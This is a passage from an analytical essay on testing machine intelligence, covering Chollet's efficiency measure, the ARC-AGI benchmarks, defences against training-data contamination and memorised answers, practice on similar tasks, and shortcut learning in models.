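The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is ten times as intelligent. Developers can't escape the penalty by building the knowledge in. A third system with 3 units of experience and priors of 47 would also score 10 / 50 = 0.2, and in the full formula its score would be even lower, because its built-in knowledge would also reduce the task's difficulty. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely affects the score, so a language model that knows a lot of history would lose very little on a geometric puzzle.

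Difficulty, priors and experience can't be calculated exactly, for the same reason as in Legg and Hutter's formula, because they all depend on the length of the shortest program for some job. Approximating them is risky because priors depend on the difference between two such lengths. Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, or 60 bits given the system. The priors are then (100 − 60) / 100 = 0.4. If the best programs a tester can find are 110 and 100 bits long, the estimate is (110 − 100) / 110, or about 0.09 instead of 0.4.

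The tester would also need a complete description of the system's starting state, including whatever a language model retained from training or the innate structure of a person's brain. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler, practical comparison in which the tester chooses systems with similar priors, fixes a level of skill and sees which system reaches it with the least experience.

### New to the system and new to its developers

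Machine-learning researchers usually test a system on data they kept out of its training. An image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, has to label photographs it has never seen. Chollet calls success on such a test system-centric generalisation. The photographs are new to the classifier, but its developers knew the test would contain only cats and dogs, and they could design the system around that.

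Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Chollet wants a test of intelligence to measure this, because otherwise developers can solve the problems themselves and build the solutions into the system. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles were like and had worked out a general method for solving them, so the program's answers were mainly evidence of his intelligence.

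Having many tasks does not make them new to the system if developers know all of them in advance. Generating new levels of a video game does not help either if developers have the program that makes the levels and can train on as many as they want. For the same reason, Chollet would bar any harness that contains knowledge of ARC-AGI's format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

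### Static puzzles built on core knowledge

Every test-taker brings some knowledge to a test, so Chollet tried to specify what knowledge ARC-AGI assumes. He took these assumptions from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people know innately. According to the theory, people expect objects to hold together, persist and affect one another by contact, and they expect some objects to be agents that pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as distance and being inside or outside something. ARC-AGI tasks are supposed to require nothing else, which rules out words, arrows and pictures of familiar things. A test-taker can therefore rely little on stored knowledge and has to work out each puzzle's rule.

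The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average) in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must produce the second.

In one task, the first grid contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second, the line continues until it touches the obstacle, then rebounds. A test-taker has to see the line and the obstacle as separate objects, notice that the line changes direction on contact, and work out the new direction. For example, if the line moves one cell up and one cell right at each step, it might continue one cell up and one cell left after contact. The test-taker then applies the rule to a grid where the line and the obstacle are in different places. The answer has to have the right grid size and be correct in every cell, and Chollet allowed three attempts.

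People made most of the tasks by hand. Chollet avoided generating them all with one program because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve every task at once. He also kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not study them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the first version's grids but made the rules harder. Its tasks may require several steps, rules applied in sequence, or symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 in the first version. The private tasks were new, but the format was already more than five years old, so developers had had plenty of time to prepare for it.

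### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of environments, handmade by human designers, that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The standard prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but the model has to discover what winning involves.

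One of these games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a harness that let the model write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. In another game, s5i5, Astra worked out that selecting the cell at (49, 18) rotated part of a mechanism. No text identifies that cell as a control, because the designers exclude letters and numbers.

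The first level of each game is easy, so players can learn the basics by trying things out. Later levels combine several mechanics, so a player who has only memorised the winning moves from level one will make little progress. In 2019, Chollet had suggested a similar improvement to ARC, letting the test-taker ask for examples and learn from feedback. Because players decide what to try, testers can also count how many actions the learning takes, and ARC Prize bases its scores on that count.

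ARC Prize also now publishes a smaller share of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments and 110 private ones. Half of the private environments are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. ARC Prize deliberately designed the private environments to share few mechanics with the public ones.

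In an early trial, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. With one such harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, up from 0% without the harness. It scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. This shows that a developer's strategy can work almost perfectly on one game and not help at all on another. ARC Prize takes the result as clear evidence that strategies designed for familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example doesn't fit that claim neatly, because TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as the researchers' targets.

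### How long each version lasted

ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years. A program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations won the first contest, in 2020. Making language models larger barely raised scores, which ARC Prize attributes to the models' dependence on patterns from training. Scores rose once systems began to adapt during the test. The best entries in the 2024 contest did this by retraining a model on each task's examples. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored higher still. Chollet responded that the benchmark was becoming saturated, according to Data Phoenix's *the newly released arc agi 2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. ARC Prize (2025) claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show when AI moved beyond pure memorisation.

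When ARC-AGI-2 came out, the models listed in eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* scored close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main development of 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a program for one task and then repeatedly improves it.

Progress on the third version was much faster. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the writer Alberto noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced its predecessor after three months, scored almost 20 times as high, and that on this trend AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's official result, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI responded later that month with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),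 which attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | Nearly 76%, or over 85% with more computing power | Data Phoenix |
| 1 | July 2026 | Opus 5 | 97.5% | The Decoder |
| 2 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% and 1.3% | eWeek |
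| 2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | Chollet and colleagues |
| 2 | End of 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| 2 | End of 2025 | Poetiq's refinement system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | ARC Prize |
| 2 | July 2026 | Opus 5 | 90.4% | The Decoder |
| 3 | March 2026 | Opus 4.6, the best model at launch | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
| 3 | July 2026 | Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Decoder |
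| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

The rows are only roughly comparable because contest entries and commercial models were tested on different private tasks, and the third version scores efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize also revised its first figures for version 3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%.

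Machines have still reached high scores sooner on each new version. It took about five years for one to score above 85% on version 1, 16 months for one to pass 90% on version 2, and a little over five months for one to reach 99.9% on version 3. The time for version 3 depends on the harness, and would be nearly 14 months if counted from July 2025, when ARC Prize released three of the games as a preview.

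### Whether anyone can measure novelty

No task that people can solve is wholly new to them. The puzzle with the rebounding line draws on a lifetime of watching things bounce, and the core knowledge priors make some overlap unavoidable. A solver who knew nothing related to a task could succeed only by luck, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner needs some assumptions that suit the problem. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls a task new should be able to say how new it is. But researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a task is from everything in a model's training data.

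Generalisation difficulty would provide such a distance if anyone could calculate it. Chollet also describes three rough levels of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a family of tasks, such as driving anywhere in the real world. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He designed ARC-AGI-1 to test broad generalisation, but listed as a weakness that he had not quantified its generalisation difficulty. He hoped to estimate it from how well people did on each task. That would help to rank the tasks, but a puzzle that people find hard may still closely resemble something in a model's training data.

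In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize checks whether games are too similar by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. If one game needs a 400-line program and another needs a 600-line program, but a single program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. This is a sensible, computable measure related to Chollet's formula, but the result depends on the programming language and on how concisely the programmer writes. It also compares the games only with one another, not with a model's training data.

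The designers also try to avoid resemblance to existing video games, which is harder to check. Mazes with guards and patrols, as in tu93, are common in video games, and a language model has probably read many descriptions of them. It could not learn from those descriptions how the guards behave in this game, but it could learn what to look for. A tester can still defend a comparative claim, such as that the private games differ more from the public ones than a new level differs from an old one. To claim that the games are new to a particular model, the tester needs evidence about the model's training as well as about the games.

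### Whether the puzzles test one narrow ability

Removing language and acquired knowledge from a benchmark makes it easier to keep the tasks new, but also leaves out most of what people use their intelligence for. The remaining puzzles may all be of one kind, so a system could become good at them without becoming more intelligent in general.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), which describes a model with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. The company trained it from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model cannot hold a conversation or write a report. If a model this specialised can roughly match o3's cheaper result, a high score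 on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general intelligence.

The result is the company's own, on public tasks that its developers could study, so it does not meet Chollet's developer-aware standard. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the second version's harder rules require something more than this approach. Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. It needed only 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task, but its score is far below that of the best general models.

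Chollet anticipated the objection in 2019. He argued that people's scores on similar puzzles predict how well they do on other mentally demanding tasks. A machine that solved ARC from the same priors as a person, he said, would probably be useful across a similar range of problems. But he called these claims highly speculative and admitted that nobody had established the test's validity. The small model is a good reason to doubt his argument for version 1, since its makers don't claim that it can replace general models on other tasks.

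ARC Prize later responded by widening the test. Version 3 requires a system to explore, choose goals, plan and infer rules. This makes it harder to dismiss as a test of a single skill, though every game still takes place on a small coloured grid. After Astra's result, ARC Prize acknowledged that the benchmark is tightly limited in scope and format, uses deterministic games, and does not represent the complexity of the real world.

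### Whether novelty wears out

A new task can become less new as developers prepare for its format. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can happen even if the test tasks stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the style of the public ones, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised on something close to almost any puzzle the test could contain, so it has little left to work out during the test. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, by accident or by design, and points to signs of ARC data in the training of one Google model.

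The third version may also have begun to lose its novelty. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, although this does not show that the company trained for it. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games he made. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8, an earlier model that it had beaten easily on ARC-AGI-3.

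Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, but says his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right. Practice on many small games might teach a model to explore carefully and test its guesses, which would be a real gain in ability if it carried over to other kinds of problems. The results on Witness suggest some of the gain did not carry over even to other puzzle games, though they come from one person's benchmark.

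ARC Prize has several defences against training for the format. It does not count results on the public games as official scores, its private games differ from the public ones, and its main leaderboard tries to discount gains from systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. These measures work well against a harness designed for particular games, but less well against a company that trains a general model on thousands of similar games, because ARC Prize can't inspect how commercial models are trained.

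The shorter lifespan of each new version doesn't show how much of the progress comes from such training, because models were also improving quickly at mathematics and programming over the same period. They might have beaten ARC-AGI-3 quickly even if nobody had prepared for it. To separate these explanations, testers would need to compare a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 with its score on equally difficult games in a format that no developer had seen. Witness is a small step toward such a comparison.

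ARC Prize's broader answer is to keep replacing the benchmark. It describes the gap between machines and people as a moving target that requires new versions. Before Astra's result, it had warned that saturating the third version would not prove that a system was AGI. Replacing a benchmark takes a lot of work, because people have to invent each game and others have to test it. ARC Prize tried 414 candidate environments on human players and ended up with 135. In September 2026 it said it was considering how the next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation.

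## Ruling out memorised answers

Once the answer to a task is in a model's training data, the task is no longer new to the model. The model can then answer correctly from memory, and most people would say that this is no evidence of intelligence. Keeping answers out of training data is hard and sometimes impossible, so it helps to know exactly why memorisation matters.

### Why a stored answer counts for little

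The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for ruling out memorised answers in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea behind Turing's imitation game, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator types.

Block imagined a typed conversation that lasts an hour. People can only type so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Suppose programmers list and store every conversation in which the machine's half makes sense. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could give sensible replies for the whole hour, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour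 is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator chooses from only 1,000 possible messages each time and sends 30 of them, there are 1,000^30, or 10^90, possible conversations, which is far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted this but replied that he was discussing what "intelligence" means, so the machine only had to be conceivable. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. But the objection still matters to a tester, because it means that any real machine that converses well for an hour on any subject must be doing more than looking up replies. The same reasoning doesn't rule out lookup on a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions, because a phone could store all the answers.

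Behaviour can provide evidence of how a system gets its answers, as long as the tester has questions that the system could not have stored. This answers another objection, that a test can observe only behaviour and so can't distinguish a lookup table from a thinker that gives the same answers. Legg and Hutter would give both full credit. The objection is correct for a fixed list of questions, but a tester can ask other questions, and a table fails at the first one it doesn't contain.

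This is also a reason to discount memorised answers even if one doesn't share Block's intuition about toasters. People care about a benchmark score because they expect to learn from it how the system will do on other questions, and a recalled answer is almost no evidence of that.

### How much a leak can raise a score

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items have leaked into a model's training data and the model recalls the answer to every one. On the other 70% it has to rely on its own ability, and its true accuracy is 50%. Its score will be:

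0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 50% = 65%

A model with no leaked items and a true accuracy of 60% would rank below the contaminated model despite being the better model. The same leak would raise the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95% to only 96.5%, so contamination distorts scores most when models still get many items wrong.

A tester who knew the size of the leak could correct the score by calculating (65 − 30) / 70, which gives 50% again. But testers rarely know what a company trained its model on. They can try to prevent leaks, or estimate afterwards how much leaks raised the score.

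### Private and semi-private test sets

The most direct defence is to keep the items secret. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes how ARC Prize divided the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 into 100 private ones, for systems that run on their own, and 100 semi-private ones, for commercial models. Contest entrants have to hand over their whole system. On ARC-AGI-2, an entry runs for up to twelve hours on four graphics processors with no internet connection (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*). No task leaves the testers' control, which protects very well against leaks. However, the best commercial models can't take part, because their owners don't hand them over and they need much more computing power.

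Secret items can still become less useful as a test, because every published score reveals a little about them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that contests over four years allowed about 10,000 evaluations on ARC's hidden tasks, which ARC's makers took as a sign that systems had become overfitted to those tasks. To see how that can happen without a leak, suppose 1,000 different systems each have a true accuracy of 50% and take a test of 100 hidden tasks. The standard error of each score is 5 points, so the luckiest system will probably score around 66%. If everyone then builds on that system, they inherit choices that happened to suit those 100 tasks. Testers can reduce the problem by limiting attempts, and entrants can help by reporting averages. Nguyen and Trinh made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and reported that one set-up averaged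 33.06% over five runs, with a best of 34.86%.

Some researchers use public items and try to disguise them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested programming agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 without telling them the name of the benchmark or the game. OpenAI released two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, after the games became public, and a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds. The paper therefore concludes from its near-perfect results only that the public games are saturated.

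### The conflict over data retention

To test a model on semi-private tasks, the tester has to send the tasks to the model's provider. ARC Prize's testing policy requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, which means keeping no copy of the tasks. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model's searches could put the tasks on the internet.

In June 2026 this policy conflicted with a new Anthropic rule. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Under these terms, ARC Prize could not run semi-private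 tasks on Fable 5 without breaking its own policy.

Anthropic argues that the risk to customers is small. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. It logs every exception and deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. A comment in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a promise not to train new Claude models on the data, though the commenter distrusts the exceptions to deletion. The argument for ARC Prize's rule is that nobody can make a leaked task secret again. ARC Prize can't inspect a company's servers, so it has to trust the company's word whether the company promises zero retention or deletion after 30 days. Zero retention is still safer because it leaves no copy that could later be exposed by mistake.

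Customers also objected, and by September Anthropic had introduced a system that it said was as private as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't give the retention terms for those runs.

### Items written after the training cutoff

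A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so a tester can score a model using only problems published after its training cutoff. Some models did much worse on these problems than on earlier ones, which suggests that they had seen some of the earlier ones.

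Testing a model on questions written after its training cutoff requires no secrecy, but each question works only until the next generation of models trains on it. New questions are easy to get when contests supply them, but laborious to produce for ARC-AGI-3, where people design each game by hand. ARC Prize plans a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly for this reason. A company may also continue training a model after the cutoff date it announces, so the model may already have seen questions that appear to be new. Even a question that is new may closely resemble an old one, so the model may not have to work out the answer.

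### Regenerated variants

A tester can change the details of an old question so that the memorised answer no longer fits. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a program that generates new examples of each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In one task, the first grid has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, some with holes. The answer puts a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. The program chooses new sizes and positions for the rectangles and keeps them from overlapping.

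Google used the generator in a 2025 contest where entrants tried to write the shortest program for each task. The organisers expected some entrants to store the published answers instead of programming the rule, so they required every entry to be correct on hundreds of new examples per task, about 100,000 in total. Storing those answers too would make a program far too long to win.

Testing a model on variants of a task can reveal that it has memorised the answer, but not that it has memorised the rule, because a model that has memorised the rule will solve every variant. This matters a lot in a test of intelligence, since finding the rule is the hard part of an ARC task. It didn't matter in the programming contest, where entrants were free to study the tasks.

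A variant can also change the question more than the tester intended. Moffitt took solution programs from BARC, a project that generates ARC-like tasks, and ran them on examples from RE-ARC, which varies features such as colours and grid sizes more freely than the original tasks. The programs gave the right answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 100% on his own examples, which stay close to the originals. If a model's score falls on variants, the tester therefore has to check that the question is still the same before attributing the drop to memorisation.

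### Marker strings

Some benchmark makers put a marker string, or canary, in every file. This long random code appears nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Testers can also give a model the first part of the code and see whether it supplies the rest, which would be nearly impossible by chance.

A marker is easy to add, but it works only if people cooperate. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks published in 2022, had a marker, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of the model's results. If someone copies the questions to a website without the code, the filter won't catch them. A model that can complete the code has probably trained on a file containing it, but that file might have been a web page about markers. If the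 model can't complete the code, it may still have memorised the questions.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

Fresh items also let a tester estimate the size of a leak that has already happened. In the example above, the model would score 65% on the old items and 50% on equally difficult new ones. With 100 items in each set, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 6.9 points, so it is just large enough to be convincing. If only 10% of the items had leaked, the gap would be 5 points, and the tester would need about 940 items in each set to be equally sure.

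In the best-known study of this kind, from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, which makes it less likely that the new problems were simply harder. But this tendency explained only about a third of the variation in the gaps, so memorised wording is probably not the whole explanation.

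In 2025, Mislav Balunović and colleagues used MathArena to test models on mathematics contests soon after they took place. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students. The best models still did well on harder contests from 2025. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it could not account for all of the models' mathematical ability.

OpenAI used a different method in February 2026, when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that a model has to fix. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully. The two faults probably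 made each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix will pass a faulty test that might reject another model's equally good fix.

ARC Prize compares public tasks with semi-private ones instead of old tasks with new ones. It accepts an outside team's result on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. This seems too strict for sets of 120 tasks each. If the tasks were random samples, a system that solved half of them would have a standard error of about 6.5 points on the difference, so a system that had memorised nothing would fail the check more often than it passed. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the two sets, which reduces the error, but probably not enough to justify a 3-point limit.

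It also checks whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time. Developers can train freely on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap also has to shrink when models get nearly everything right, as the best models now do on ARC-AGI-1.

### The colour code that nobody had given the model

ARC-AGI's files store each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9. The software that displays the puzzles to people shows each digit as a colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model instructions that did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's written reasoning nevertheless described the 3s as green and the 6s as magenta. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data.

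The match is unlikely to be luck. If the model had assigned ten colours to ten digits at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both 3 and 6 right. It also can't have used the most familiar colour code in computing, because the standard codes for text terminals make 3 yellow and 6 cyan.

But the model could have learned the colour code without seeing any hidden tasks, because ARC Prize published its training tasks for people to use and many papers and programs repeat the code. Chollet and colleagues do not claim that the hidden tasks leaked. They say they can't tell whether Google trained on ARC data deliberately, or how much it helped.

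Scores on ARC-AGI-1 also give weak evidence that models have not memorised its hidden answers. ARC Prize lists ten results from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5%, and none higher. Most likely, the models all fail the same one or two tasks, perhaps because the official answer is wrong or ambiguous. A model that had memorised the official answers would pass those tasks too.

### Whether practice on similar tasks is cheating

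The hardest case is a model that has never seen a test item but has been trained on thousands of artificial tasks of the same kind. None of the defences above rules this out, because the test items stay hidden and the model works out each answer rather than recalling it.

Nguyen and Trinh show that producing such tasks takes little computing power. They wrote a small programming language for grid puzzles and had a computer search it for rules. A typical rule picks out one object, changes its shape and draws the result. The computer kept a rule only if it behaved differently from every other rule in the collection. It kept a task only if the examples ruled out the most similar rules and the task couldn't be solved by any of 12 simple shortcuts, such as swapping two colours or copying an earlier answer. Building the collection of 12,000 rules took about 56 hours without graphics processors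 or language models, and the rules eventually produced 95,993 tasks.

Adding artificial tasks to the training data did not help. The starting model, from NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. After further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, it scored 31.72%. After training on the real tasks and all the artificial ones together, it scored 28.61%, no better than the starting model.

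This result counts against the idea that any large supply of puzzles will raise a score. However, NVARC had already trained the model on artificial puzzles, so there may have been little left to gain. The new tasks also looked different from real ones, with grids about twice as large, and the answer had the same shape as the question in only 10% of examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. Practice may help much more when it closely resembles the test, and a large company could produce far better imitations.

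ARC Prize calls this kind of preparation overfitting because it leaves the model with little to work out during the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* similarly complains that companies will optimise for any target with a prize attached, and that this produces specialised puzzle-solvers instead of general intelligence.

The reply is that people learn by practice too. Studying thousands of games isn't considered cheating in chess, and an adult who solves an ARC puzzle has spent decades handling objects and recognising patterns. If practice made a model better at working out unfamiliar rules, that improvement would be real.

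This reply is right about skill, but it doesn't fit how people took the ARC tests. Members of the public solved ARC-AGI-2 tasks with no training on the format, so their results show what they could do with a new kind of puzzle. A model's results don't show this if it has practised on a million similar puzzles. Psychologists make the same distinction when they test people. Practice raises scores on intelligence tests, but Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found in a 2007 review that the gains tended to be largest on the parts of a test least related to general intelligence.

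Whether the practice spoils the result therefore depends on what the tester claims:

- If the claim is that the model can solve grid puzzles of this type, practice is no objection. A good score on hidden tasks is enough.
- If the claim is that the model acquires skills efficiently, the practice has to count as experience. Under Chollet's measure, a model that needed a million tasks to reach the level a person reaches after three examples is far less intelligent than the person. A tester who doesn't know how much the model practised can't support the claim.
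- If the claim is that the model can handle kinds of problem that nobody prepared it for, practice on this kind of problem removes most of the evidence. The tester needs a kind that the developers did not expect.

ARC Prize wants to make the second and third claims, so it is right to worry about practice. A company choosing a model for routine work usually needs only something like the first claim and can reasonably ignore the objection.

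ARC Prize tries to discourage narrow preparation by testing commercial models only from companies that earn more than $10 million a month from their models. It reasons that paying customers will demand general ability. The rule should exclude a model that can only solve puzzles, but a general model whose training also included a million puzzles could still qualify.

The dispute over Opus 5 shows how hard it is to use scores alone to tell the claims apart. Guanghan Ning had said that the model's results on Witness were consistent with training on similar games. According to The Decoder, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that Ning's clearest example was one unusual game, and that an older Anthropic model also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being much worse overall. Ning then accepted that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects the same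 pattern as in programming, where models first mastered the popular benchmarks and became more widely useful as developers trained them on more varied problems. If he is right, practice can eventually produce general ability, but a high score on the first benchmark models practise on doesn't show that they have it yet.

Two other models illustrate the problem, with almost the same scores on grid puzzles but very different scores on games. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 96.5% and 83.9%. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. The harness may explain part of the difference. Inkling 2 Small may also have had more practice on grids, or it may lack something that only the games require, such as the ability to explore. In any of these cases, nobody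 could have predicted the difference from the grid puzzle scores.

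## Ruling out right answers reached for the wrong reasons

A system can answer questions it has never seen and still lack the ability the test is meant to measure. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He got new sums right, so he could not have memorised the answers. But the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Hans couldn't do arithmetic. He stopped tapping when he saw his questioners move slightly, which they did without meaning to when he reached the right number.

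Hans was using a shortcut, and machines do the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and based its prediction on how common pneumonia was there.

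Suppose 80% of the scans from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 10% from hospital B, and the test has 1,000 scans from each. The rule "pneumonia if the scan is from A" correctly classifies 800 scans from A and 900 from B, or 85% of the total, although it gives the same answer for sick and healthy patients at hospital A. Keeping the test scans out of the training data doesn't reveal that a model is using this rule, because new scans from the same two hospitals have the same correlation between hospital and pneumonia.

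### Baselines, missing information and changed surfaces

A simple way to start looking for shortcuts is to score a rule that obviously lacks the intended ability. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports such a baseline for a test in which a model sees five pairs of grids and decides which follow an ARC rule. To pass, it has to judge all five correctly. About 71% of the pairs break the rule, so a program that always answers "invalid" should pass about 0.71^5, or 18%, of the time. It scored 16.0% on 50 new tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.0% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14.0%. Those two results are no evidence that the models could tell valid pairs from invalid ones. When a baseline does badly, the tester has ruled out that one shortcut, but others may remain.

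Next, the tester can remove information that the task should require. Geirhos and colleagues cite systems that answered questions about a film without seeing it. Such systems must have inferred the answers from the questions or memorised them. With ARC, a tester could delete the example pairs and show only the final grid. A model that still gave the right answer could not have worked out the rule from the examples. Failure would show that the model needs the examples, though it might not use them as the designers intended.

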